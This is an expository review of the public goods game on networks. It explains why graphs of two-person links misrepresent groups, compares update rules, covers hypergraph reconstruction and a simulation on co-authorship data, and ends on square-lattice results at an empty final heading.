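# Public goods games in groups: why networks of two-person links fall short

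## The public goods game and how it is put on a network

The public goods game is a simple model of cooperation in groups. Each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common pot. The pot grows by a fixed factor, and then every member takes an equal share of it, including those who paid nothing. Biologists use the game to describe microbes that release a useful chemical, which also benefits cells that make none of it. Other researchers have applied it to scientists writing a joint paper and to countries trying to stabilise the climate.

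Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviour spreads through a population when players who earn more have more offspring or more imitators. Much of this work places the players on a graph, a network in which each node is a player and each link joins exactly two players. A graph suits two-player games, but the public goods game usually has three or more players, so putting it on a graph takes extra assumptions.

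### One group, one round

Suppose a group has g members and a contribution is one unit. A cooperator contributes and a defector does not. If n members cooperate, the pot holds n units, the multiplication factor R turns them into R n, and each member's share is R n/g. The payoffs are therefore:

- defector: R n/g
- cooperator: R n/g − 1

The ratio r = R/g, called the reduced factor, is what each member gets back from one contributed unit.

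Take g = 5 and R = 3, with three cooperators. The pot of 3 becomes 9, and everyone's share is 1.8. The two defectors keep 1.8 and the three cooperators net 0.8. Now let one of the cooperators hold back instead. The pot of 2 becomes 6, the share drops to 1.2, and the player who held back has 1.2 instead of 0.8. Meanwhile each of the other four has lost 0.6. The same thing happens wherever the group starts:

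| Cooperators among the other four | Payoff from defecting | Payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The gap is 0.4 in every row because it does not depend on how many others cooperate. If m of the other members cooperate, a defector gets R m/g, and a player who switches to cooperation gets R(m + 1)/g − 1. The difference is R/g − 1, which does not contain m. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) gives the same quantity with its sign reversed, 1 − R/g, as the net cost of contributing. Whenever R is below g, a player does better by defecting, whatever the others do.

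The group earns n(R − 1) in total, which rises with every contribution as long as R is above 1. The game is a social dilemma when R is between 1 and g. With g = 5 and R = 3, for example, five cooperators earn 2 each and five defectors earn nothing, yet each player still gains by defecting. With g = 2, this is the prisoner's dilemma. When R is above g, the dilemma disappears because each contributed unit returns more than one unit to the player who contributed it.

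### Random groups and the replicator equation

The usual benchmark is a well-mixed population, one in which groups form at random and everyone may meet everyone. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, spell out what this means for a group game. If a fraction x of a very large population cooperates, each of a player's g − 1 co-players is a cooperator with probability x, independently of the rest and of what the player does. On average, then, cooperators and defectors both sit with (g − 1)x cooperators. Their average payoffs are

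W_D = r(g − 1)x and W_C = r(g − 1)x + r − 1,

and the gap between them is r − 1 again, at every x.

The replicator equation turns this gap into a forecast. In words: the share of a strategy grows at a rate proportional to how far its payoff lies above the population average. For two strategies that comes to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(W_C − W_D),

which for the public goods game is x(1 − x)(r − 1). The factor x(1 − x) is positive as long as both strategies are present, so the sign of r − 1 decides everything. With r = 0.6 and half the population cooperating at the start, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks as e^(−0.4t), and by t = 10 fewer than 2% still cooperate. At r above 1 cooperation takes over just as surely. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) likewise averages payoffs over random groups, and for the linear game, in which each extra contribution adds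 the same benefit, it has the same boundary: defection dominates below R = g and cooperation above it.

That boundary, R = g or equivalently r = 1, is the benchmark for every network model. A model's critical factor is the lowest value of R or r at which cooperation survives or is favoured. If it is below r = 1, the population's structure helps cooperators in a way that random mixing does not.

Taylor and Jonker introduced the replicator equation in 1978. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) lists four assumptions behind it: the population is infinitely large, players meet at random, there are no mutations, and strategies grow in linear proportion to payoff differences. A network breaks the assumption that players meet at random, and many network models also drop linear growth because they use a different rule for copying strategies.

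### Evolution by imitation

In a network model, strategies usually spread by imitation rather than reproduction. Players play the game, look at what others earned, and sometimes copy another player's strategy. *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that imitation rules can differ in whom a player imitates and with what probability. Three kinds of update rule are common.

Under the gentlest kind, a player picks one neighbour at random and copies that neighbour with a probability that rises with the payoff gap. In *proportional imitation* the probability is the gap divided by the largest gap possible, and it is zero if the neighbour earned less. The *Fermi rule* replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve,

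probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own. The number β sets how sharply players respond to payoffs. At β = 0 they toss a coin, and at very large β they copy any better earner for certain. In between they make mistakes, and now and then copy somebody who did worse.

*Copy the best*, or unconditional imitation, is deterministic. The player copies the highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than the player did.

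The remaining kind, often called a *Moran* or *death-birth* rule, has the player choose a model in proportion to payoff: a neighbour who earned twice as much is twice as likely to be the one copied. (Payoffs in the public goods game can be negative, so modellers may first shift them all upwards. Some versions also count the player among the candidates.)

The rules can treat the same situation quite differently. Suppose a player earned 1, has three neighbours who earned 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and the largest possible gap is 2. The chances are then as follows, with β = 1 for the Fermi rule and the player left out of the candidates for the Moran rule:

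| Update rule | Copies the 0.5 | Copies the 1.5 | Copies the 2 | Copies nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | 0% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 75% |
| Fermi | 12.6% | 20.7% | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Copy the best | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Proportional to payoff | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% | 0% |

The choice of update rule can decide which strategy wins on a network, but it generally does not in a well-mixed population. Roca and colleagues note that proportional imitation in a large well-mixed population reproduces the replicator equation exactly, apart from the time scale.

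Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, point out that models assume people copy better-earning neighbours, but such imitation did not emerge in experiments. A critical factor calculated from any of these imitation rules therefore describes the model, and applying it to people requires separate evidence.

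### Why a graph suits a game for two

In a two-person game, the links of the graph alone determine who plays with whom and who can copy whom. Each link is one game, so a player with four neighbours plays four games, adds up the payoffs, and compares the total with each neighbour's total.

Researchers found network reciprocity in this setting, which is the advantage cooperators gain when local interaction lets them cluster and meet each other more often. The best-known demonstration is a 1992 paper by Nowak and May, which put the prisoner's dilemma on a square grid. In the version that Roca and colleagues re-simulated, each player has eight neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T (between 1 and 2) from a cooperator, and the other payoffs are zero or close to it. Cooperation survived on the grid over a good part of this range of T, although it dies out throughout the range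 in a well-mixed population.

The mechanism can be seen at a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5. A defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. Under copy-the-best, the rule Nowak and May used, the border defectors switch to cooperation if 3T is less than 5, which means T below about 1.67. The border cooperators keep cooperating because the cooperators behind them have eight cooperating neighbours and earn 8. The block of cooperators therefore grows one row at a time.

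With proportional imitation, Roca and colleagues found that the grid hardly helped cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Copying under this rule is partly random, borders do not stay straight, and a cooperator who sticks out from the block faces more defectors. The difference between update rules also resolved a dispute over the snowdrift game, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. One team had reported that a grid promotes cooperation in that game and another that it often inhibits it, but the two teams had used different update rules. Under copy-the-best, the grid helps until the temptation T reaches about 1.7, and under proportional imitation only until about 1.15.

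According to a well-known formula for network reciprocity, cooperation is favoured if the benefit of a cooperative act divided by its cost exceeds the average number of neighbours. This formula also holds only under certain conditions, which *Close spatial arrangement of mutants favors and disfavors fixation* gives as a death-birth update rule and weak selection (the game has only a small effect on who gets copied). The intuition behind the formula is that with fewer neighbours, a larger proportion of a cooperator's neighbours are cooperators too.

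For a public goods game with groups of equal size, it is easy to work out how much clustering would be enough. Let cooperators have, on average, a cooperators among their co-players, and let defectors have b. Then the average payoff of a cooperator, per game, exceeds that of a defector if

a − b > 1/r − 1.

With g = 5 and R = 3, the right-hand side is 0.67. A cooperator's disadvantage inside each group is therefore offset if its four co-players include, on average, two-thirds of a cooperator more than a defector's do. In a well-mixed population a − b is zero, so r has to reach 1. This comparison cannot replace a simulation, because it uses only averages and players on a network copy particular neighbours. But it does show that a network has to give cooperators more cooperating co-players than defectors have, and that whether it does so depends on who is in which group.

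### Making groups out of links

Gómez-Gardeñes, Romance and colleagues (2010) point out in *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* that a graph's links determine who plays whom in two-player games but give no information about how to assemble larger groups, so the modeller must assume how those groups form.

Most of the literature has assumed the neighbourhood-group rule, under which each player forms one group with all the players linked to them. N players then define N groups. A player with d neighbours belongs to d + 1 groups, one centred on the player and one centred on each neighbour. The group centred on the player has d + 1 members. On a square grid where everyone has four neighbours, each player belongs to five groups of five.

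As a result, players share pots with people they have no link to. If Ann is linked to Bob and Bob to Carol, then Ann and Carol both belong to Bob's group, and each earns from the other's contribution even if they aren't linked. A player's payoff therefore depends on neighbours and neighbours of neighbours, but the player can copy only neighbours. In a two-person game, by contrast, the people who affect a player's payoff are the same people the player can copy.

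The rule also leaves open how much a cooperator pays. Two conventions are in use:

- *Fixed cost per game.* A cooperator puts one unit into every group, and so pays d + 1 units in all.
- *Fixed cost per player.* A cooperator has one unit in total and divides it equally, putting 1/(d + 1) into each group.

If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the choice between a fixed cost per game and a fixed cost per player only changes the scale of the payoffs. On an uneven network it matters a good deal. With a fixed cost per game, a cooperator with 4 neighbours pays 5 units in total and one with 99 neighbours pays 100. With a fixed cost per player, each pays one unit in total, so the first puts 0.2 into each pot and the second puts in 0.01. Within any one group, a cooperator earns less than a defector by exactly the amount it contributes, which is almost nothing for the well-connected player.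 Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues consider the fixed cost per player the better description of scientific work, since a researcher with many projects has less time for each.

Uneven networks bring two more complications. First, groups differ in size, so the same R gives a different r in groups of different sizes. With R = 3, a contributed unit returns 0.6 to its contributor in a group of five and 0.03 in a group of a hundred. Authors often divide R by the *average* group size to get a single number, which hides this spread. Second, a player in a hundred groups can accumulate a large total payoff just by playing often. In some models, players compare these totals when deciding whom to copy, while in others they compare payoffs divided by the number of games played. Two papers that both use "the public goods game on a network" can therefore differ on all these points.

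### Three charges against graphs

A more basic criticism is that none of these conventions will do, because a graph is the wrong object to use. *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks* (Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues, 2021) makes this criticism to motivate its own model, which uses hypergraphs, in which a single link can join a whole group. It raises three objections to graphs.

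The paper states that "classical networks do not provide a unique procedure for defining a group". This is hard to dispute as a statement about graphs. The neighbourhood-group rule is one way to define groups, but a modeller could just as well count every set of players who are all linked to each other. Tests are needed to show whether the groups produced by a wrong rule differ much from the real ones, and whether the critical factor changes when the real groups are used instead.

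*Unlinked members of a group cannot imitate each other.* Members of the same group are often not all directly connected, and this, according to Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues, "prevents strategy changes among them". If Ann and Carol share a pot but have no link, Ann cannot learn from Carol's success. This limit applies to any model in which players copy only those they are linked to. A simulation can test whether it affects the level of cooperation by changing who may copy whom while keeping the groups the same.

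*There is no basis for reciprocity or reputation.* Players who return favours, or who judge others by their record, have to know who did what. The paper argues that it is "impossible to implement" such mechanisms without knowing who is connected to whom within a group. This is the most ambitious of the charges and seems the least secure, because the neighbourhood-group rule does list the members of every group, rightly or wrongly, and a modeller could let all of them observe one another. Even a correct list would not be enough by itself, since people who share a pot may see only how much is in it and not who contributed.

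## Guessing groups from links: a four-person example and a network of physicists

A modeller who has only a list of links must guess which people share a pot. A bad guess can make the payoffs inaccurate and even reverse the players' ranking, as an example with just four people shows.

### Four people and three sets of payoffs

Suppose that A, B, C and D have four links between them: AB, AC, BC and CD. A and B cooperate, C and D defect, R is 1.8, and each game costs a cooperator 1. The links come from two real groups, one of A, B and C and the other of C and D.

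In the group of three, the two contributions total 2 and grow to 3.6, so each member's share is 1.2. A and B net 0.2 each, and C keeps all 1.2. Nobody contributes in the group of two, so D earns 0.

If we know only the links and not the groups, one guess is that each link is a two-person game. A and B then earn 0.8 each from playing each other, and each loses 0.1 against C by paying 1 and getting 0.9 back. A earns 0.7 in total and D still earns 0. These amounts are wrong, but A still earns more than D.

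The neighbourhood-group rule produces four groups. The groups centred on A and on B both consist of A, B and C, and A earns 0.2 in each. The group centred on C contains all four people, so the 3.6 is split four ways. A pays 1 and gets back 0.9, while D gets 0.9 without paying anything. The group centred on D contains only C and D and yields nothing. In total, A earns 0.3 and D earns 0.9.

| Groups | A | B | C | D |
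|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real: ABC, CD | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| One game per link: AB, AC, BC, CD | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood-group rule: ABC, ABC, ABCD, CD | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

D's 0.9 comes entirely from A and B, who have no link to D and never shared a group with D. In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions*, Wei, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call such effects between unlinked players unrealistic. Changing the payoff convention does not fix this. If players compare their average payoff per game, A has 0.1 and D has 0.45. If each cooperator splits a single unit among its groups, A has 0.1 and D has 0.3.

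The reversal affects what C does next, because C may copy any of its neighbours, A, B and D. Under the Moran rule, C picks a neighbour to copy with probability proportional to payoff. With the real groups, D earns nothing, so C is certain to pick A or B and become a cooperator. With the neighbourhood-group rule, C has a 60% chance of picking D and continuing to defect. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, C's chance of switching to cooperation is 18% with the real groups, 17% with two-person games and 3% with the neighbourhood-group rule. Under copy-the-best, the guess makes no difference, because C earns the most in all three cases and keeps defecting.

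So the cruder guess, one game per link, comes closer to the truth here than the rule meant for groups, though this depends on R. The neighbourhood-group rule puts A and D in the wrong order when R is between 1.5 and 2.25, while one game per link does so only when R is between about 1.33 and 1.5. Above 2.25, all three versions put A ahead.

### One graph, many lists of groups

The graph in the example is a projection, which links every two players who share at least one group but doesn't record the groups themselves. Other lists of groups have the same projection. CD has to be a group, since no larger set containing C and D has all the necessary links. The triangle could come from the three pairs AB, AC and BC, or from the group ABC with any number of those pairs, including none. That makes nine possible lists, if no group occurs twice.

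At R = 1.8, A's payoff ranges from 0.1 to 1.0 across the nine lists, while D's is 0 in all of them. So if the graph is a projection, D cannot have earned more than A, and the neighbourhood-group rule gives an outcome that none of the possible lists would give. The error comes from the group of four around C. If all four people had shared a pot, the projection would contain the links AD and BD, which it does not. The same contradiction arises in any projection unless it consists of separate clusters in which every two members are linked.

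The rule is easier to justify where links mean something other than shared membership. Suppose they join neighbouring households, and each household has a well that it maintains and uses together with the people next door. Centring a group on every household is then exactly right. Perc and colleagues similarly point out that, to decide which yeast cells form a group, a modeller would need to know how the cells are arranged and how fast the relevant chemistry runs.

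They also give a slightly larger example in which the rule goes wrong. Six people work in four groups, and one person shares a group with each of the other five. The neighbourhood-group rule infers six groups from the projection, with 6, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 members. These sizes are enough to reconstruct the links, and no four people are all linked to one another. So none of the real groups can have more than three members, but one inferred group contains all six people.

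Modellers often have to start from links. Young, Petri and Peixoto (2020), in *Hypergraph reconstruction from network data*, give the example of a large American study in which adolescents named their friends. Friends often spend time in groups, but those groups can't be identified from a survey of pairs alone.

### Cliques

The obvious alternative to the neighbourhood-group rule is to look for *cliques*, sets of players who all have links to one another. Every real group becomes a clique in the projection. In the four-person example, the cliques that aren't part of a larger clique are ABC and CD, which happen to be the real groups.

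However, not every clique is a group. In *Networks beyond pairwise interactions*, Battiston, Cencetti and colleagues (2020) describe five nodes, a to e, with one group of three (abc) and three pairs (ad, cd and ce). The projection also contains the triangle acd, which looks the same as abc even though its sides come from the group abc and the pairs ad and cd. A modeller who counts every triangle as a group would wrongly include acd, while counting only pairs would miss abc.

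How often triangles mislead depends on the data. Battiston and colleagues report on a study of co-authorship in preprints from 2007 to 2016, across 18 subject categories. In the great majority of cases where each pair among three authors had written a paper together, all three had also shared a paper. Treating a triangle as a shared paper would usually be right for such data, but it would not show how many papers the three wrote together or whether two of them also published without the third.

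Mathematicians have worked out exactly when cliques are enough to identify groups that form at random. Suppose that among n people, every possible set of three is a group with the same small probability, and the average number of memberships per person grows in proportion to n^δ. A given pair then shares a group with probability roughly n^(δ−1). A false triangle forms when all three pairs are linked through other groups, which happens with probability roughly n^(3(δ−1)). A given set of three is a real group with probability roughly n^(δ−2). False triangles are therefore rare compared with real groups if 3(δ − 1) < δ − 2, or δ < 1/2.

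Bresler, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Partial and Exact Recovery of a Random Hypergraph from its Graph Projection*, proved that this limit applies to every method. Listing the triangles recovers nearly all the groups and adds few false ones when δ is below 1/2. Above 1/2, no method can recover more than a vanishing share of the groups, even if the data also record how many groups each pair has in common. For groups of g members, the boundary is (g − 1)/(g + 1), or 3/5 for groups of four and 2/3 for groups of five.

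Recovering the complete list without error is harder for groups of three or four. The boundary is then 2/5 for groups of three and 4/7 for groups of four. The obstacle is what *Thresholds for Reconstruction of Random Hypergraphs From Graph Projections* (2025) calls an ambiguous graph, which at least two equally short lists of groups can explain. Suppose the link PQ lies in two triangles, PQX and PQY, and other groups account for the remaining sides of both. PQ must then come from one more group of three, which could be either triangle.

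Among 10,000 people in random groups of three, the boundary lies at about a hundred memberships each, and most people belong to far fewer groups than that. But real groups aren't random, and they vary in size. Young and colleagues tested cliques on 11 datasets in which the groups were known, such as the boards of companies. They projected each dataset onto a graph and treated every maximal clique, one that no further node can join, as a group. In many of the datasets this recovered almost none of the real groups, probably in part because real groups overlap heavily and lie inside one another. If three people form a group and two of them also form one of their own, the maximal clique contains all three, so the method misses the pair.

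### Reconstruction by probability

Young and colleagues propose a statistical method that does better. It gives a probability to every list of groups that could lie behind a graph. A list whose projection differs from the graph in even one link gets a probability of zero. The remaining lists all fit the graph perfectly, so their ranking depends on a prior assumption about which lists are likely. Young and colleagues assume that the number of groups formed by any particular set of people is random, with an average that depends only on the size of the set. They deliberately leave these averages vague. As a result, a list is less probable if it repeats groups or includes groups that the graph doesn't require.

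For the four-person graph, with groups of at most three, their formula makes the list ABC, CD about five times as probable as the list of four pairs. The first list is correct here. If the four people had only ever met in pairs, the graph would have been identical, and the formula would still have favoured ABC, CD by the same margin, but that list would have been wrong. The preference comes from the assumption that shorter lists are more likely, and no computation on this graph can test that assumption.

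The method beat maximal cliques on all 11 datasets, often by a wide margin, and the authors describe its results as "good but imperfect". They scored it by dividing the number of groups on both the real and reconstructed lists by the number on at least one of them. They counted repeated groups only once, because a projection doesn't show repetition. This matters for a public goods game because two people who run ten projects together play ten games, but a reconstruction with a perfect score could still include only one.

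Young and colleagues also use a graph of American college football teams, with a link between any two that met in the autumn of 2000. The most probable list contains 30 groups of more than two teams, although each match has only two sides. They are looking for groups that explain the fixtures, such as conferences whose members all play one another. These may well be the right groups for studying how the season was organised, but they would be wrong for modelling a public goods game that takes place at each match. The method can find a compact explanation for a set of links, but the modeller still has to know what kind of group plays the game.

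The method also shows which groups are uncertain. In the football graph, 16 groups of three, 70 pairs and 9 larger groups had a probability between 5% and 95%. A modeller could draw many lists of groups in proportion to their probability, run the public goods game on each, and see how much the critical factor varies. If it hardly varies, the missing information has little effect on the result.

### Writing the groups down

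Known groups can be recorded in several equivalent ways. A *bipartite graph* has two kinds of node, players and groups, and a link means a player belongs to a group. For the four people above, with ABC as group 1 and CD as group 2, the links are A1, B1, C1, C2 and D2. In a *hypergraph* the only nodes are players, and each group is a single link, called a hyperedge. Here the hyperedges are ABC and CD. A *set structure* treats each group as a set and the players as its elements.

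Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, point out that hypergraphs and bipartite graphs are mathematically equivalent. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues say the same of hypergraphs and sets. Choosing among them is largely a matter of convenience. Peña and Rochat find bipartite graphs easier to use, while Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues chose hypergraphs because many tools for ordinary graphs carry over to them.

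None of these formats determines the game. A list of groups shows who belongs together, but the modeller must still decide what game the members play and whom they copy. Evolutionary set theory, an earlier model, placed players in sets but had them play two-person games.

The equivalence also narrows the case against graphs to those whose only nodes are players. Each link in a bipartite graph joins just two nodes, but the graph still records group membership without loss because the groups have nodes of their own.

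A *simplicial complex* is a more restrictive format, a list of groups that must also include every subset of each listed group. If ABC is on the list, so are AB, AC and BC. Unlike a graph, a simplicial complex can distinguish three people who met together from three who met only in pairs, but it can't show whether three people who met together also met in pairs. Battiston and colleagues consider the condition reasonable for many social gatherings, where a meeting of three includes contact between each two. They object to it for scientific papers, since three people can write a paper together without any two of them publishing as a pair.

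The condition can add public goods games that no real group plays. If every listed group of two or more plays a game, the real groups ABC and CD produce five games instead of two, and A earns 0.9 instead of 0.2. A modeller can avoid this by running games only in groups that aren't part of a larger group, but then a real pair inside a real group of three never gets its own game.

### Physicists and their papers

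Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues could compare the guessed groups with real ones because their dataset recorded the real groups. They used condensed-matter physics papers from a preprint server and treated each paper as a group with its authors as members. The full dataset has 16,726 authors and 22,015 papers, but they kept only the largest connected part, which has 13,861 authors and 19,465 papers.

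They ran the game on this population in two ways. One version used a bipartite graph of authors and papers, in which each paper's co-authors played one public goods game. The other used the projection, which links any two people who had written a paper together, and formed groups by the neighbourhood-group rule. An author in this graph has 6.44 co-authors on average, so the average inferred group has 7.44 members.

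| | Real groups | Inferred groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 19,465 | 13,861 |
| Average members per group | 2.76 | 7.44 |
| Average groups per author | 3.87 | 7.44 |

The two versions differ even more in their largest groups. The distribution of authors per paper falls off exponentially, so very large teams are rare. The distribution of co-authors per author falls off much more slowly, and a few authors have a great many. Under the neighbourhood-group rule, each of these well-connected authors becomes the centre of a huge group that never wrote a paper together. Peña and Rochat note that this is built into the rule, because it makes group sizes vary exactly as much as the number of groups each person belongs to.

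Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues tried three update rules (Moran, Fermi with β = 1, and copy-the-best), each with a fixed cost per game and with a fixed cost per player. Each simulation began with a randomly chosen half of the physicists cooperating. After 100,000 rounds, the team measured the share of cooperators over another 10,000. In some cases under the Moran and Fermi rules, every simulation ended in full cooperation or full defection. For those cases, the team ran at least 1,000 simulations and reported the fraction that ended in full cooperation.

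In all six combinations, cooperation began at a lower R with the real groups. The gap was widest under the Moran rule. The results for the real groups also varied less between update rules, which is reassuring because those rules strongly affect two-person games on a grid.

With a fixed cost per game, the real groups supported cooperation at values of R between 1 and 2, although the Moran rule required a higher R. When R is below 2, every paper with two or more authors is a social dilemma, so cooperation survived at these values because of how the papers connected people, not because the groups were too small to pose a dilemma.

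With a fixed cost per player, the critical R was lower still and could fall below 1. When R is below 1, the pot shrinks, and a population of cooperators is worse off than a population of defectors. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues attribute the low critical R to physicists with very many papers, who put almost nothing into each one and collect a share from all of them. Their co-authors see the high total payoff, copy the strategy that seems to have earned it, and become cooperators. The low critical R therefore partly results from players comparing total payoffs.

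The data on the physicists show only which groups they worked in, not who did the work on a paper and who did little, so "cooperation" here always refers to simulated players placed in real teams.

### How much of the difference is group size?

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues concluded that the real group structure promotes cooperation and called it a new mechanism, separate from the known effects of networks. Peña and Rochat offered "a simpler explanation": the inferred groups are larger, and larger groups need a higher R.

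We can calculate how far this explanation goes under random mixing. For contributions to break even on average with a fixed cost per game, the reduced factor R/g has to average at least 1 over all memberships. The average of 1/g is the number of groups divided by the number of memberships, which is 1 divided by the average group size. R therefore has to be at least the average group size, which is 2.76 for the real groups and 7.44 for the inferred ones. The difference in group size alone raises the required R by a factor of 2.7.

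The critical R on the projection would have to be more than 2.7 times the critical R on the real groups to show that the real groups help cooperators in some further way. An equivalent test is to divide R by the average group size in each version and compare the reduced factors. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues compared only R, which is not enough to support the claim of a new mechanism.

In another experiment in the same paper, they did divide R by group size to get r. They used artificial networks of 5,000 players with groups of exactly 3, 5 or 7. Each newcomer formed a new group with an existing player, chosen with probability proportional to that player's number of memberships, and filled the remaining places with people who already shared a group with that player. With a fixed cost per game and the Moran or Fermi rule, cooperation dominated at r above 1 and fell quickly below it, somewhat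 faster in larger groups, so the transition came at an R of roughly 3, 5 and 7. With a fixed cost per player and the Fermi rule, the curves for the three group sizes coincided near r = 0.2, so the transition came at an R of about 0.6, 1 and 1.4. In these cases the required R is close to proportional to group size. The increase in average group size from 2.76 to 7.44 could by itself produce a large part of the gap in the physics data, and perhaps all of it.

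Copy-the-best was the exception. With groups of 5 and 7 and a fixed cost per player, cooperation appeared at low values of r but increased extremely slowly as r rose. The simulations settled within a few rounds into full cooperation or full defection, depending on how the best-connected players started. Dividing by group size doesn't remove all the differences under this rule.

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues grant that group size plays a role and call it an "obvious fact". They reply that this effect of size is part of the error they warn about, since someone who works from the projection puts people into groups that are too large and then overestimates the R that cooperation needs. That defence is sound, because for a practical question, such as whether these teams could sustain cooperation at R = 2, it doesn't matter whether the wrong answer comes from the size of the groups or from their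 arrangement.

Battiston and colleagues attribute the result to a combination of small groups and very unequal numbers of memberships, which leaves many high earners in small groups. However, a follow-up study that held group size fixed found more cooperation when memberships were spread evenly. Peña and Rochat suggest a cleaner test that compares the real bipartite graph with randomised versions of itself. This could be done by shuffling who wrote which paper while keeping each author's number of papers and each paper's number of authors the same. If cooperation began at the same R after the shuffle, group sizes and numbers of memberships would fully explain the result. If it began at a higher R, who works with whom would matter too. When Peña and Rochat shuffled an artificial network of this kind in simulations, the results hardly changed, but that network was generated with the neighbourhood-group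 rule rather than from real teams.

In both versions of the physics study, authors could imitate any coauthor but nobody else. This is a sensible control, because a change in who may copy whom cannot directly explain the result. But people can copy everyone they play with in the real groups, and not everyone they play with in the inferred ones. This mismatch could account for part of the gap. The six combinations of update rule and cost rule cannot separate its effect from that of group size, because the mismatch is present in all of them.

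## Square lattices: sharing a group without sharing a link

Among the physicists, group size, number of memberships and the choice of whom to copy all varied together. On a lattice, a regular grid where every player has the same number of neighbours, group size and number of memberships are the same for everyone. This makes lattices useful for studying an odd effect of the neighbourhood-group rule, which is that two players can share a group without being linked.

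### The standard model

In the usual set-up, described by Perc and colleagues, players fill a square grid whose opposite edges join, so no player is at an edge. Under the neighbourhood-group rule, each player belongs to five groups of five. Half the players, chosen at random, start as cooperators. At each step the computer picks a player and one of its neighbours, adds up what each earns in its five groups, and applies the Fermi rule to decide whether one copies the other.

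Lattice papers usually use the Fermi rule with a noise parameter K = 1/β, so copying becomes more random as K rises. Total payoffs grow with the number of groups, so many authors report K/g instead. In groups of five, K = 0.5 gives K/g = 0.1.

Javarone and Battiston (2016), in *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, quote the standard thresholds for K = 0.5. Cooperators die out below R = 3.75 (r = 0.75), defectors die out above R = 5.5 (r = 1.1), and the two coexist in between. In a well-mixed population, both changes happen at R = 5. The lattice therefore lets some cooperators survive below R = 5, but it also lets some defectors survive above it, where a player's own contribution returns more to them than they put in.

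In Javarone and Battiston's simulations of 10,000 players, the two thresholds moved towards each other as K rose, and met at R = 5 once K reached about 10. Cooperators on a lattice therefore need some players who respond to payoffs. When Javarone and Battiston mixed such players, at K = 0.5, with players who always decided by coin toss, coexistence was possible with only about 3% of the population responding to payoffs.

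### Twelve co-players, four of them linked

A player in five groups of five has 20 co-memberships, four in each group. They do not fall on 20 different people. The grid below gives the number of groups that each nearby player shares with the player in the middle:

| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | **player** | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

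The player shares two groups with each of its four neighbours, one centred on itself and one centred on the neighbour. It also shares two with each of the four diagonal players, because it has two neighbours in common with each of them, and one with each of the four players two steps away in a straight line. That makes 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 shared memberships, 12 of them with players it has no link to and cannot copy.

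If a player has n₁ cooperators among its neighbours, n₂ on the diagonals and n₃ two steps away in a straight line, it receives r(2n₁ + 2n₂ + n₃) from their contributions. A cooperator also contributes 5 and gets 5r back from its own contributions. A diagonal player therefore affects a player's income as much as a neighbour does, although the drawn lattice shows no link between them.

### The first lattice results

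Early simulations had already shown that local groups let cooperators survive below R = g. Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, mainly studied players who may opt out of the game, but first ran it with cooperators and defectors only. On a square lattice with groups of five, cooperators survived above R = 4.526, or r = 0.905. Just above this threshold, they lived in isolated colonies that wandered, merged and split.

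To save computing time, Szabó and Hauert counted only the payoff from the group centred on each player, rather than summing over all five groups as in the full game. This shortcut changes the threshold a fair amount, although they expected it to make little difference. Their noise of K = 0.1 on the payoff from one group is equivalent to K = 0.5 on a total over five, and at that noise the full game has a threshold of r = 0.75. They also charged a small cost for changing strategy, but a later version without that cost has a threshold of about 0.915, so the cost does not explain the gap. In the one-group version, a player's income depends only on players it has a link to. Adding the other four groups makes income depend on the diagonal and two-step players too, and cooperation becomes easier.

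Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, compared several neighbourhoods under a form of proportional imitation. In their two-person version, a player met one randomly chosen neighbour at a time. In the group version it played with the whole neighbourhood at once. The lowest values at which cooperators survived were:

| Neighbours | Two-person game: R | Two-person game: r | Group game: g | Group game: R | Group game: r |
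|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | not run | not run | 5 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 1.675 | 0.84 | 7 | 2.75 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 1.735 | 0.87 | 9 | 3.265 | 0.36 |

Hauert and Szabó concluded that cooperation gets harder in larger groups, which is true in terms of R. But the threshold in terms of r falls from 0.48 to 0.36, so the advantage over a well-mixed population grows with group size. Claims in later papers that large groups "promote" cooperation refer to r, so they are compatible with Hauert and Szabó's conclusion.

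The table also shows how much the critical r depends on the update rule. With groups of five, it is 0.48 here and 0.75 under the Fermi rule at K = 0.5.

### Noise and triangles

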